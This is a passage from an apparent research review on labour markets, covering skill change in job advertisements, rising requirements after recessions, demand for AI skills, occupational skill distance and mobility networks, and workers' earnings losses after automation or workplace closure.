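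US survey data for 2009 to 2017 show a similar pattern. Early in their careers, computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45 per cent more than a comparison group of graduates, but at age 50 they earned 33 per cent more. For business graduates, the lead fell from 38 to 20 per cent. The shrinking lead seems to come from the job rather than the degree. Graduates in other subjects who took computing or engineering jobs started with a lead of nearly 40 per cent, which halved within a decade, while the relative earnings of computer science and engineering graduates who worked in other fields rose as they aged.

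Many people leave technical jobs before their skills become outdated. Among computer science and engineering graduates, 59 per cent worked in computing or engineering at age 26 and 41 per cent at age 50, and moves into management outside those fields explained nearly all of the difference. Those who stay and change employers have to keep their skills up to date. About 41 per cent of advertisements for technical jobs listed a new skill, whether the employer wanted a beginner or someone with 12 years' experience. In other occupations, the share fell from 29 per cent for entry-level jobs to 24 per cent for jobs that required at least four years' experience.

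These comparisons have a weakness, because the survey's 50-year-olds and 24-year-olds are different people. The older group studied in the 1980s, and their degrees may have been worth less from the start. Promotion also works differently across careers. Deming and Noray also have evidence that does not depend on comparing generations in this way. Using newspaper advertisements collected by Atalay and colleagues, they found that the rate of skill change in science and technology jobs more than doubled between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s, rose again later in the 1980s and fell in the 1990s. The pay of workers aged 23 to 26 in those jobs, relative to older colleagues, rose and fell with it. Their premium was close to zero in 1974–78, 24 per cent in 1983–88 and 8 per cent in 1994–98. Outside science and technology, the rate hardly changed, so these data give little support to the idea that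 all work keeps changing faster.

A skill can also become obsolete without much harm to the people who have it. Deming and Noray cite research by Horton and Tambe, who found that employers quickly lost interest in Flash programmers after Apple announced that it would stop supporting Flash. The programmers' wages did not suffer, because they soon picked up other technical skills, though a secretary may find that harder to do.

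### Recessions and rising requirements

Some economists expect firms to reorganise in bursts during recessions, when stopping to install new systems and retrain people loses fewer sales than in good years. Hershbein and Kahn tested this with nearly 100 million US job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015, covering 381 metropolitan areas.

Hershbein and Kahn compared areas that the 2007–09 recession hit hard with areas that it hit lightly. They predicted each area's job losses from the industries it had before the recession and how those industries then fared nationally. An area full of car plants, for example, counts as hard hit because car-making shrank across the country. They used predicted losses because actual losses also depend on people moving in or out, which makes them an unreliable guide. Using a form of difference-in-differences, they compared changes since 2007 in an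 area at the 90th percentile of predicted losses with those in an area at the 10th.

In 2007, 34 per cent of advertisements stated an education requirement. By 2010, that share had risen by 5.4 percentage points more in the hard-hit area than in the other, and 4.1 points of the gap remained in 2015, long after unemployment rates had converged. Experience requirements followed almost the same path, rising by 5.0 points more in the hard-hit area, and 85 per cent of that difference lasted. Requirements for computer skills and for cognitive skills, such as research and analysis, each rose by about 2 points more. In Detroit and Pittsburgh, for example, about a third of advertisements stated an education requirement in 2007, but by 2010 the share had risen by nearly 10 points more in Detroit than in Pittsburgh.

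The gap came from changes within occupations, not from a different mix of jobs. Firms that raised their requirements also tended to buy more computers, and 60 to 70 per cent of a firm's average increase between 2007 and 2010 remained in 2015. In areas hit hard by the recession, employers cut routine manual jobs, such as machine operation, and left their skill requirements largely unchanged. In routine clerical and sales jobs, they asked for more skill, and both pay and employment later grew modestly compared with other areas.

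A simpler explanation is that employers get choosier when more people apply. Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2015) tested this in *Upskilling* using the return of US troops from Iraq and Afghanistan, which added job seekers in particular places and occupations for reasons unrelated to local employers. They estimated that the growing number of job seekers explained roughly 30 per cent of the rise in requirements between 2007 and 2010. In the 2020 version, Modestino and colleagues found the same pattern even when comparing advertisements by the same firm for the same job title.

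Hershbein and Kahn reply that this account relies too heavily on a temporary dip in 2012. Within occupations, their estimate for education requirements fell from 5.3 points in 2010 to 2.4 in 2012, but was back at 4.9 by 2015. Their results also barely changed when they controlled for the local supply of skilled workers. Both accounts could be partly right. If extra applicants explain 30 per cent of the rise, new technology is a plausible explanation for the other 70 per cent.

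Blair and Deming, in *Structural Increases in Skill Demand After the Great Recession*, add that the share of vacancies requiring a bachelor's degree rose by more than 60 per cent between 2007 and 2019. Employers probably did not raise their requirements because they could be choosier, since workers were becoming scarcer for much of that time. Part of the rise may reflect employers stating requirements they had previously left out. In Hershbein and Kahn's data, the share of advertisements with a minimum of a bachelor's degree rose from 17 per cent in 2007 to 27 per cent in 2010–15, but the share stating any education requirement rose from 34 to 57 per cent. Among advertisements that stated a requirement, the proportion asking for a bachelor's degree fell from 50 to 47 per cent. Hershbein and Kahn compare areas with each other, which removes the effect of any nationwide change in how often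 employers state their requirements.

### Advertisements during the pandemic

In spring 2020, employers in most countries cut back on job advertising at the same time. The OECD's *Navigating skill demands in turbulent times* (2021) finds that by April, new online postings had fallen by about 60 per cent on average from their level in January and February 2020. The drop was larger at first for jobs that required secondary education or less, but later in the pandemic it was larger for jobs that required a degree.

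The averages do not show how differently postings changed across jobs with similar entry requirements. In Europe, postings in hotels and restaurants were down by 70 per cent in April. In the United States, vacancies in order processing and packaging rose by nearly 50 per cent, as people shopped from home. British postings for paramedics and emergency medical technicians rose by 34 per cent between March and November. Across the European Union, postings for office and customer service clerks fell by 20 to 30 per cent, even though much clerical work can be done from home.

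In Australia, the number of new job postings requiring work from home doubled between May and August 2020 and kept rising until the end of the year. Britain and Canada also had large increases. Some of the Australian growth must reflect the general recovery in hiring after April. The postings are still better evidence of what employers did than Dingel and Neiman's scores, which only estimate which jobs people could do at home. But growth in remote work need not mean that skill requirements changed, since a posting for a remote accountant may list the same skills as one for an accountant in the office.

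These data show less evidence of a surge in demand for digital specialists. Most of the growing occupations the OECD describes were in healthcare and logistics. In *Human-centred digital transitions and skill mismatches in European workplaces* (Pouliakas and Santangelo, 2026), a collection from the EU's vocational training agency, Cedefop, three Lightcast researchers found that growth in European advertisements for AI skills slowed in 2020 before picking up again. Another chapter estimates the share of vacancies that employers would probably struggle to fill. For information technology professionals, it fell from 5.1 per cent in 2021 to 3.1 per cent in 2023, so any shortage the pandemic caused was already easing.

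### Demand for AI skills

AI was affecting other hiring in some workplaces well before ChatGPT. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022) tracked online vacancies at US establishments (individual sites such as an office or a factory). Between 2010 and 2018, AI vacancies grew rapidly, mainly at establishments whose workers did tasks that suited the AI of the time. As these establishments adopted AI, they hired fewer people for other positions and changed the skills they asked for in the remaining ones.

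However, Acemoglu and colleagues detected no effect on employment or wages across whole occupations and industries. One would expect this if few employers had adopted AI. If 2 per cent of establishments cut their hiring by a tenth, total hiring would fall by 0.2 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from other changes. The same cut at half of all establishments would reduce total hiring by 5 per cent.

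The Lightcast chapter in Pouliakas and Santangelo's collection has newer figures for the EU. Gsavalia, Gatti and Pelucchi searched for seven groups of AI skills, including machine learning and computer vision, and report that AI-related postings rose from 0.032 per cent of all postings in 2019 to 0.087 per cent in the first half of 2024. These shares are a safer guide than the number of AI-related postings, which grew faster, from 10,270 in all of 2019 to 36,935 in those six months. Dividing the counts by the shares gives about 32 million postings of all kinds in 2019 and 42 million in half of 2024. Hiring cannot have grown that much, so the database must have been covering more of the market.

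The chapter's shares also contradict each other, because it puts generative AI alone at 0.13 per cent of postings in 2024 but all AI skills together at 0.087 per cent. The label on one chart may explain this, as it describes the lower series as postings for "AI titles". If so, the lower figure counts jobs with AI in their name, such as AI engineer, while the higher one includes marketing jobs that mention ChatGPT.

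Either way, the numbers are small, and they depend heavily on what counts as an AI skill. Deming and Noray found that 20.4 per cent of US science and technology vacancies required machine learning or AI in 2019, up from 3.9 per cent in 2007. If science and technology jobs made up only a twentieth of all postings, these AI vacancies would be about 1 per cent of the total, more than ten times Lightcast's European figure for 2024. Differences between the two labour markets are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

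Demand for AI skills also varies widely between occupations. In 2024, they appeared in 73 per cent of EU postings for data scientists and 23 per cent of those for robotics engineers, but in only 0.9 per cent of those for human resources managers and 0.6 per cent of those for office managers. The Lightcast researchers divide occupations into those that build new products with AI, those that use it to change processes and those that use it to improve existing work. They report that the "build" group's share of AI postings rose from 22.4 to 27.4 per cent between 2019 and 2024, and interpret this as a shift from efficiency towards innovation. Their method doesn't support that conclusion, because they put an occupation in the "build" group if a large share of its postings mentioned AI, whatever the AI was for.

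Their data stop in mid-2024, so they don't cover more than two years of rapid progress in AI. The chapter also doesn't track whether employers in exposed occupations added or dropped other skills, as Acemoglu and colleagues found they did in the 2010s. A low share of advertisements asking for AI skills doesn't mean that few people use AI at work. Employers rarely ask for skill with email because they assume everyone has it, and they may come to treat chatbots the same way.

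### How far to trust an advertisement

An advertisement lists the skills an employer would like, but the person hired may lack half of them. Advertisements also don't show changes in the work of existing staff. If an office with 100 invoice clerks buys new software and trains them to use it, their work changes but nobody posts a vacancy. Growing firms post more vacancies than others, so they have more influence on the results. For these reasons, Hershbein and Kahn also checked employment, wages and computer purchases, and their conclusion about technology depends on those checks as much as on the advertisements.

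Online advertisements cover professional jobs well, but cover jobs that need little formal education less well. The Lightcast researchers warn that small employers in Europe may also be under-represented. In the Cedefop chapter on hard-to-fill vacancies, comparable estimates from advertisements and from a 2021 survey of workers had a correlation of 0.87 across occupations and 0.60 across countries. Advertisements therefore seem to rank occupations well and countries less well. Most of the studies here rely on advertisements to track change over time, but a comparison for a single year cannot show whether they do so accurately.

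Deming and Noray's measure is particularly sensitive to changes in wording. If 40 per cent of an occupation's advertisements replaced "teamwork" with "collaboration", the share asking for "teamwork" would fall by 0.4 and the share asking for "collaboration" would rise by 0.4. This would add 0.8 to the score, more than a quarter of the average, even though the work had not changed. Deming and Noray group related phrases partly to avoid this. Software names are less prone to the problem, because an employer who asks for Python instead of Flash almost certainly wants a different skill.

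Longer advertisements can also distort measures of skill change. The share of advertisements that listed at least one specific skill rose from 73 per cent in 2007 to 91 per cent in 2010–15, so Hershbein and Kahn measured computer and cognitive skill requirements only among those that did. This does not correct for longer lists of skills, which generative AI makes likely. A manager who uses a chatbot to draft an advertisement can include a dozen plausible requirements without considering whether the job needs them.

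When advertisements are easier to write, firms can also more easily advertise jobs they don't intend to fill, perhaps to collect CVs or to appear to be growing. Suppose that 10 per cent of genuine advertisements mention AI and 50 per cent of these empty ones do. If the empty ones grow from 5 to 20 per cent of the total, the share of all advertisements mentioning AI rises from 12 to 18 per cent, with no change in what any real job requires. Researchers would need payroll records to find out that nobody had started in the empty jobs.

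## Moving between occupations: distance and speed

Job advertisements show what employers want from the people they hire, but a shrinking occupation may hire hardly anyone. People retire or leave for other jobs every year, so employers can cut staff for a while by not replacing them. How far an occupation can shrink before layoffs begin depends on this turnover.

### Why the harm reaches newcomers first

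Take an occupation of 100,000 people in which 3,000 retire and 5,000 leave by choice each year. If demand stays the same, employers hire 8,000 replacements. If demand falls, the year looks like this:

| Fall in demand | Jobs left | Openings | Layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| 5% | 95,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 8% | 92,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | 85,000 | 0 | 7,000 |

A 5 per cent fall in the number of jobs causes no layoffs, but it removes five-eighths of the openings that newcomers need to enter the occupation. Layoff figures would therefore not show that most of that year's trainees could not find work.

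The speed of a fall in employment matters as much as its size. If the 15 per cent fall takes three years, at 5,000 jobs a year, and 8 per cent of the remaining staff still leave each year, employers don't need to lay anyone off. Over the three years there are 7,800 openings, compared with 24,000 if employment had not fallen.

However, people leave by choice only if they have another job to go to. If related occupations are shrinking too and only 2,000 people leave by choice, a 5 per cent fall in jobs leaves no openings for new entrants, and an 8 per cent fall forces 3,000 layoffs. The totals also assume that employers share the cuts evenly. When one company closes its office, its staff lose their jobs even if other companies are hiring in the same occupation.

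### Waiting for the next generation

Growing occupations also depend on turnover, because people starting work can train for them. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) argue in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* that an economy relies more on these newcomers when skills are specific, meaning workers who are productive with one technology are much less productive with another.

Their model has two technologies, and an innovation in one raises pay for the people who work with it. Other workers move into that work if the higher pay outweighs what they lose by doing something unfamiliar. The more specific their skills are to their current work, the fewer move and the wider the pay gap grows. A wide gap attracts more young people, who choose what to learn according to the pay they expect over their whole careers. When change depends on these new entrants, the workforce changes only as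 fast as older workers retire.

Employment can take a long time to shift towards a new kind of work if existing workers don't switch. Suppose that 10 per cent of existing workers do the new work and none of the others move into it, while 30 per cent of newcomers choose it. If newcomers replace a fortieth of the workforce each year, the share doing the new work reaches only 15 per cent after ten years and takes forty years to reach 30 per cent.

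Adão and colleagues compare two periods in US history. After 1900, electricity and assembly lines raised demand for machinists, toolmakers and other factory trades. After 1980, information and communication technology (ICT) raised demand for workers such as scientists and managers. They use census data on men aged 16 to 64 to measure how employment changed in the occupations most concentrated in the affected industries.

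Factory occupations had grown relative to others by 1920. In ICT-intensive occupations, relative pay rose in the 1980s, but relative employment hardly changed until after 2000. The employment response over 40 years was about half as large as in the factory period, and workers aged 30 to 64 contributed almost nothing to it. The response among workers under 30 was 124 per cent larger than among older workers in the ICT period, compared with 21 per cent larger in the factory period.

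Pay rose two decades before employment did, which helps to rule out the idea that ICT simply spread slowly, since slowly growing demand would not have produced that order. Adão and colleagues also present evidence against the idea that ICT favoured the young directly. The pay gap between younger and older workers did not widen in ICT-intensive occupations, and German data show that both age groups used computers and the internet about equally in comparable jobs.

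Specific skills fit the evidence better. The tasks in ICT-intensive occupations differed more from those in the rest of the economy, while factory occupations in 1900 had no such gap. Among occupations exposed to ICT, those with more unusual tasks had weaker employment growth and stronger pay growth. The employment response was about 60 per cent smaller in an occupation whose tasks were one standard deviation more unusual than average.

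The comparison of tasks is the weakest part, because no comprehensive task data exist for 1900. Adão and colleagues had to apply modern ratings, grouped into only three kinds of task, to both periods and assume that the ranking of occupations had stayed much the same. Two periods are also a small sample for a general rule. Still, in all 17 developed countries they checked, recent employment growth in ICT-intensive occupations was stronger among younger workers. An earlier working paper, *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations*, found the same age difference in training.

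Young people are the first to suffer when an occupation stops hiring, but they are the best placed to train for another one. Older workers keep their jobs for longer but have fewer jobs to move to if they are laid off.

### Measuring how far apart two jobs are

Skill distance puts a number on how different two occupations are. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, calculated it from a German survey that asked employees which of 19 tasks they did at work. Each occupation becomes a list of 19 numbers, the shares of its workers who do each task. For two occupations with shares a and b, the distance is

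1 − Σ(a × b) / √(Σa² × Σb²)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists when both are drawn as arrows from the same point. The distance is 0 if two occupations use tasks in the same proportions and 1 if they have no tasks in common.

Gathmann and Schönberg publish the shares for teachers and bakers, so the distance between them can serve as an example:

| Task | Teachers | Bakers | Product |
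|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching or training others | 0.914 | 0.343 | 0.314 |
| Organising, coordinating or managing staff | 0.394 | 0.299 | 0.118 |
| Researching, evaluating or measuring | 0.340 | 0.136 | 0.046 |
| Manufacturing or installing | 0.020 | 0.879 | 0.017 |
| The other 15 tasks | | | 0.144 |
| Total | | | 0.639 |

The squared shares add up to 1.459 for teachers and 1.235 for bakers, and the square root of their product is 1.342. Dividing 0.639 by 1.342 gives 0.476, so the distance is 1 − 0.476, or 0.52. For comparison, paper processors and printers are 0.002 apart, and bankers and unskilled construction workers are 0.94 apart.

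Half of the overlap between teachers and bakers comes from teaching. The bakers who reported teaching presumably meant showing apprentices how to make bread, which does little to prepare them to teach a class of children. The survey has only one category for teaching, so the formula counts both as the same.

### How far people move

Gathmann and Schönberg combined these distances with the social security records of more than 100,000 West German men who started work in 1975 or later. They compared the men's actual changes of occupation with random moves, in which the chance of entering an occupation depended only on how many people it employed. The median distance was 0.38 for actual moves and 0.51 for random ones.

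People tend to move to occupations similar to their own, but not as similar as one might expect. A quarter of the actual moves covered a distance of about 0.6 or more, which is further than from teacher to baker. Moves also get shorter with experience, especially for graduates. Their average distance fell by 0.16 over ten years in work, compared with only 0.03 for men with vocational training.

Workers lose more pay when they move to a more distant occupation. Gathmann and Schönberg estimate that a graduate displaced after ten years in an occupation would lose 12.3 per cent of his wage by moving to a similar one (at the 10th percentile of distance) and 30.1 per cent by moving to a distant one (at the 90th). They based these figures on the wages of men whose plants had closed, which excludes people who left for a better offer. The estimates include only the value of lost experience, so a man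 who also had an unusual talent for his old work would lose more.

### Moving up and moving down

The formula gives the same distance from teacher to baker as from baker to teacher. It also ignores how much of each skill a job needs, so two occupations with the same mix of tasks have a distance of zero even if one is far more demanding. *Skill Mismatch and the Costs of Job Displacement* (Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold, 2023) therefore replaces the single distance with two numbers, both measured in years of education or training. Skill shortage is what a worker would have to learn for the new job, and skill redundancy is what the worker already knows but would no longer use.

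Suppose an invoice clerk's job needs two years of training in bookkeeping and an accountant's needs five. A clerk who becomes an accountant has a shortage of three years and no redundancy. The reverse move involves a redundancy of three years and no shortage, so the accountant could start immediately but would no longer use the most valuable part of their training.

In German records for 1975 to 2010, 36 per cent of displaced workers who changed occupation moved up, into jobs that mostly demanded new skills, and 35 per cent moved down, into jobs that mostly left old skills unused. Over the next 15 years, those who moved up earned on average 8.9 per cent less than before they lost their jobs, and those who moved down earned 22.4 per cent less. Most of this difference remained when Neffke and colleagues reweighted the groups to have similar characteristics before the layoff, though the records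 do not measure ambition or confidence. A long move is therefore not always a bad one if most of the distance consists of new skills to learn.

Neffke and colleagues find that job changers tend to move up in expansions and down in recessions, and that younger workers move up more often than older ones.

Research on how skills fit together helps to explain why moving up is harder. Cantillan and Bucca (2026), in *Structurally Conditioned Diffusion Reproduces Skills-Based Stratification*, draw on two earlier findings. Hosseinioun and colleagues found that skills are nested, so occupations with narrow requirements mostly need a subset of the skills that broader ones need. Workers moving to a broader occupation must learn the missing skills in order, because the advanced ones build on the basic ones. Alabdulkareem and colleagues found that workplace skills form two clusters, one social and cognitive,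 the other sensory and physical. A warehouse worker who wants an office job therefore has few shared skills to build on.

Office work could, in principle, come to need more of the skills the warehouse worker already has. Cantillan and Bucca tested how skill requirements spread between 873 US occupations from 2015 to 2024. When one occupation relied heavily on a social or cognitive skill, better-paid occupations that did not yet rely heavily on it began to in 20.7 per cent of cases, and worse-paid ones in 14.9 per cent. For physical skills, the figures were 10.3 per cent for better-paid occupations and 19.5 per cent for worse-paid ones. Nursing jobs, for instance, came to need more of the digital record-keeping already common in administrative healthcare jobs, but those administrative jobs did not come to need nurses' manual skills. These figures measure job requirements rather than workers'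 moves, so they don't show how many workers were stuck in their occupations, but they suggest that physical skills are not becoming a way into better-paid work.

People in the same occupation also differ in how easily they can leave it, which the occupation's average skill distance does not show. In *Worker specialization and the consequences of occupational decline*, Ek (2025) used Swedish registers to estimate how much worse off each worker would be in their best alternative occupation. As demand for routine work fell, generalists, who had good alternatives, were more likely to leave, and their wages then grew about as fast as those of similar workers who had started outside routine work. Specialists mostly stayed, and their wages grew more slowly.

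### A network of moves

Skill distance also leaves out competition. A payroll clerk may be well qualified for a nearby job, but so may thousands of others who have just lost theirs. del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2021), in *Occupational mobility and automation*, built a simulation to include this. They linked 464 US occupations according to how often people moved between them from 2010 to 2017. The simulation then runs in rounds:

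1. Some workers in every occupation lose their jobs at random, and some vacancies open at random.
2. An occupation with more jobs than employers now want sheds extra workers. One with fewer opens extra vacancies.
3. Each unemployed person applies for one job. The chance of choosing an occupation is proportional to its number of vacancies multiplied by the strength of the link from the person's last occupation.
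4. Each vacancy goes to one of its applicants at random. A vacancy with no applicants stays open.

del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues (2019), in *Automation and occupational mobility*, an earlier version, set each round at 6.75 weeks. In each round, 1.6 per cent of workers lose their jobs at random, and employers close 16 per cent of the gap between the jobs they have and the jobs they want.

Because of the third rule, automation in one occupation also affects jobseekers in others. Suppose an unemployed invoice clerk has a link of 0.55 to invoice work, 0.30 to general office work and 0.15 to sales, and these have 20, 40 and 20 vacancies. Multiplying each link by the number of vacancies gives 11, 12 and 3, so the clerk applies for office work with a probability of 12/26, or 46 per cent. If software cuts the invoice vacancies to 2, that probability rises to 75 per cent. Office clerks looking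 for work then have more competitors, even though none of their own work has been automated.

For the automation shock, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treated Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation as the share of an occupation's working hours that disappears. They then shortened everyone's hours to keep the total number of jobs the same. For example, if two occupations have 100 workers each and lose 80 and 20 per cent of their hours, the remaining work is split 20 to 80, so employers need 40 workers in the first and 160 in the second, and 60 people have to move. The change takes 30 years in the simulation, with most of it happening in about ten.

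In del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' model, unemployment rises from 5.3 per cent to a peak of 6.7 per cent when workers move along the real occupational network, although no jobs disappear overall. When everyone can apply for any job equally easily, it rises only from 4.1 to 4.7 per cent. Long-term unemployment (more than 27 weeks) rises from 2.1 to 2.6 per cent on the real network but stays nearly flat when workers can apply anywhere. This is probably because neighbouring occupations tend to have similar automation scores, so many people lose their jobs while their most obvious alternatives are also shrinking.

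Dispatchers and pharmacy aides both have an automation probability of about 0.72, but long-term unemployment rises by 21 per cent among dispatchers and falls by 17 per cent among pharmacy aides, who can move easily into growing occupations. Long-term unemployment also rises among childcare workers and electricians, whose own work is hard to automate, because displaced workers from other occupations apply for their jobs. An exposure score alone would not predict either result. Dworkin (2019), in *Network-driven differences in mobility and optimal transitions among automatable jobs*, linked occupations by required skills instead of past moves and likewise found that the links worsened the effects of automation in some sectors and eased them in others.

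The size of the effect depends heavily on the shock. When del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used scores for how well machine learning suits each occupation, overall unemployment hardly changed, because the scores are similar across occupations and so few people had to move. The network mostly hurt low-paid occupations under Frey and Osborne's scores, but its effects had no significant correlation with pay under the machine-learning scores. Scores for language models vary widely between occupations and are highest for office work, so a shock based on them could leave people stuck in quite different parts of the network.

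The simulation also has no school leavers or retirement, so everyone who has to move is already in the workforce. Adão and colleagues, by contrast, found that newcomers did nearly all the adjusting to ICT. In reality, some of the 60 people in the example would retire instead of changing occupation, and young people would fill some of the new jobs. The simulation therefore probably overstates how many experienced workers have to switch, and it cannot show what happens to people looking for their first job.

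### Counting the safer jobs within reach

In *Graph-Based Analysis of AI-Driven Labor Market Transitions*, Dawoud, Samir and colleagues (2025) tried to list the specific moves open to people in threatened jobs, using 9,978 Egyptian job advertisements from 2024. They used a language model to extract the skills in each advertisement and scored how much of the work generative AI could do. The score was 60 per cent or more in 2,089 advertisements. They called a move from one of these jobs feasible if the new job had a lower score, shared at least three skills with the old one and used at least half of the old job's skills.

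Only 24.4 per cent of the high-risk jobs had a feasible move. But the result depends on the rule:

| Skills in common | Share of old skills used | High-risk jobs with a feasible move |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | Any | 61.3% |
| At least 4 | At least 30% | 31.4% |
| At least 3 | At least 50% | 24.4% |
| At least 5 | At least 50% | 11.7% |

Dawoud and colleagues conclude that about three-quarters of high-risk workers need substantial retraining. However, they counted job advertisements rather than workers, and an occupation with one advertisement could employ one person or a thousand. The advertisements also came from online recruitment sites, which may under-represent informal work, about 30 per cent of the country's employment.

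Another problem with the rule, which can be seen from Neffke and colleagues' two numbers, is that it limits how many old skills go to waste but not how many new ones the worker needs. If an advertisement for a clerk lists six skills and one for a manager lists twenty, the rule counts the move as feasible when they share three, even though the clerk lacks the other seventeen. This may be why management jobs in professional services and hospitality appear among the safe destinations. A limit on new skills would lower the 24.4 per cent further.

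Nor does the count include competition. A thousand clerks could all have a feasible move to the same ten vacancies.

### Barriers that skill data miss

Maps based on skills show which jobs people might be able to do, while those based on past moves show the jobs people actually took. Past moves reflect barriers such as licences and low pay, but they don't reveal which barrier was responsible. If few people become electricians, the work may be hard to learn, or people may have the ability but not the licence, and each problem needs a different remedy. Licensing also affects who is harmed, because a rule that keeps displaced workers out of a trade protects the people already in it.

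Neither kind of map accounts for location. Dawoud and colleagues' rule compares only skills, and in del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' simulation an unemployed worker can take a vacancy anywhere in the United States. In practice, someone with a mortgage or a sick parent may only consider jobs within an hour's drive. This is why Manning and Aguirre's index of adaptive capacity includes local job density. However, distance does not always slow adjustment. As Adão and colleagues point out, many people who took factory jobs in the early 1900s had to move from the countryside to a city, yet employment adjusted faster then than it later did to ICT.

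A pay cut can put people off a job they could do well. Helm, Kügler and Schönberg (2025), in *Displacement Effects in Manufacturing and Structural Change*, find that manufacturers historically paid both low-wage and high-wage workers substantially more than other employers would have. If a machine operator earns 3,000 euros a month and 500 of that is the employer's premium, moving to a job with identical tasks but no premium means a 17 per cent pay cut, even though the skill distance is zero. They also find that workers displaced from manufacturing lose considerably more pay than those displaced from services, especially if they were low-paid. An operator may reasonably hold out for another factory job, even as those jobs become rarer.

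Employers also have preferences that skill lists leave out, such as for people who have done the same job before. The simulation fills each vacancy at random from its applicants, so if two out of ten have done the job before, there is an 80 per cent chance that one of the other eight gets it. If the employer insists on experience, that chance is zero. Employers can more easily insist when they have many applicants, so a move that looked feasible before a recession may be closed to the people who lose their jobs in it.

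## What happens to workers after automation or layoff

Skill distances and networks of past job moves show which jobs a worker might be able to move into. Economists measure what workers actually lose through automation or job loss by following the same people for years in tax and social security records, which Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands keep in great detail. Their studies cover three different events: an occupation that shrinks over decades, an employer that automates, and a workplace that closes.

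### When an occupation shrinks slowly

Workers in gradually declining occupations lose fairly little on average. In *Individual consequences of occupational decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023) compared Swedes in shrinking occupations with similar workers in other occupations, taking account of their cognitive and non-cognitive skills. In an earlier version, Edin and colleagues (2019) explain that they used employment forecasts to identify declines that people had not anticipated. This matters because the most employable workers may leave first if they see a decline coming, and a comparison that includes only those who stay would exaggerate the harm.

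Occupational decline reduced average earnings between 1986 and 2013 by no more than 2 to 5 per cent. For someone on level pay, that is 7 to 17 months' earnings over the 28 years. Affected workers earned less while in work, worked for fewer years, and spent more time unemployed or retraining. People who started near the bottom of their occupation's pay range lost considerably more than average. Many people can retire or find other work over 28 years, so these losses are a poor guide to the effects of a faster decline.

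### When the employer automates

Automation at a worker's own firm is more sudden. Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, used a Dutch survey of firms' spending on outside automation services, such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. Their data cover 35,567 firms from 2000 to 2016, with about 5 million workers a year. They count a firm as automating in the year when this spending, relative to its other costs, jumps to at least three times the usual level. About 29 per cent of the firms had such a year.

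Bessen and colleagues compared workers at firms that automated between 2003 and 2011 with workers at firms that automated at least five years later. They matched the two groups on sector, year and earlier pay, and included only people with at least three years at the firm. They did not use firms that never automated as the comparison because employment at automating firms grew about 2 percentage points a year faster, which would have made the results misleading.

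Workers' earnings fell behind those of the comparison group by 1 per cent in the year of automation, and the gap widened by half a percentage point a year, reaching 3 per cent in the fifth year. The losses added up to 10 per cent of one year's earnings, or about €4,000. In the published version, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) put the total at 9 per cent. Benefits replaced only about 15 per cent of the loss.

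Automating firms did not carry out mass dismissals. In the fifth year, their workers had a 12.5 per cent chance of leaving, compared with 8.8 per cent in the comparison group. Over the five years, they spent about 13 extra days out of work, while daily pay among those with jobs did not clearly fall. Bessen and colleagues conclude that lost days of work drove the loss in earnings, but 13 days is only 4 or 5 per cent of a working year, too little to explain the whole loss. A fall in daily pay too small to detect could explain much of the rest.

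Older workers, lower-paid workers and those at small firms seemed to lose somewhat more earnings. Workers who had joined within the previous three years lost nothing on average, perhaps because they had fewer skills specific to the firm, or because the firm had hired them with the new technology in mind. Jumps in spending on computers had no detectable effect on earnings, but that may not apply to AI because the survey question on computers covered hardware but not software.

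An average for a whole workforce can also combine some workers' gains with others' losses. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, followed 333,000 Dutch industrial workers from 2009 to 2020. After a firm adopted robots, wages were 5.4 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been for workers whose tasks robots can do, such as blue-collar workers with routine tasks, and 3.4 per cent higher for other workers.

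Much of this difference arises because firms that later bought robots already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs robots could not do. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared the same individuals over time, the loss shrank to 1 per cent and the gain to 1.5 per cent. The loss therefore fell by four-fifths, although they describe the reduction as about half. They also found that robots harmed workers with replaceable tasks at competing firms, an effect that a study of adopting firms alone would miss.

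In Germany, robots eliminated more jobs for newcomers than for existing staff. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) compared local labour markets whose industries were more or less exposed to robots. An earlier draft, *German Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2017), estimated that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs, for a total of roughly 275,000 between 1994 and 2014. This was almost 23 per cent of the decline in German manufacturing employment. New service jobs made up for the loss.

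Existing manufacturing workers who were more exposed to robots were more likely to stay with their employer, though not always in the same tasks. Factory employment fell because factories created fewer jobs for young people. According to the draft, this stability came with lower wages. Dauth and colleagues found losses mainly among medium-skilled machine operators and gains among managers. Tracking only existing staff would show lower pay for some of them but miss most of the jobs that disappeared.

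### When the workplace closes

Economists often study workplace closures because nearly everyone loses their job. In an ordinary layoff, the employer may keep its best workers, and those it dismisses might have earned less even if they had kept their jobs.

In *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, Athey, Simon and colleagues (2023, updated 2026) studied about 180,000 people who lost their jobs in 21,000 Swedish workplace closures between 1997 and 2014. The workers were aged 24 to 60 and had at least three years' service. The researchers matched each of them with three similar workers at workplaces that stayed open. A year after the closure, the displaced workers earned 24 per cent less than their matches, and after ten years they still earned 8 per cent less. In the first year, 13 per cent had no earnings, compared with 3 per cent of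 the matched workers.

*Adjusters and Casualties* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) follows 15,500 workers who lost their jobs when West German firms with at least 50 staff closed between 2000 and 2005, a time of high unemployment. It estimates each worker's earnings loss by comparing their earnings with a synthetic control, a weighted average of the earnings of up to 20 people who kept their jobs. These people had the same gender, education, occupation and broad industry as the displaced worker, and their earnings had followed a similar path before the closure.

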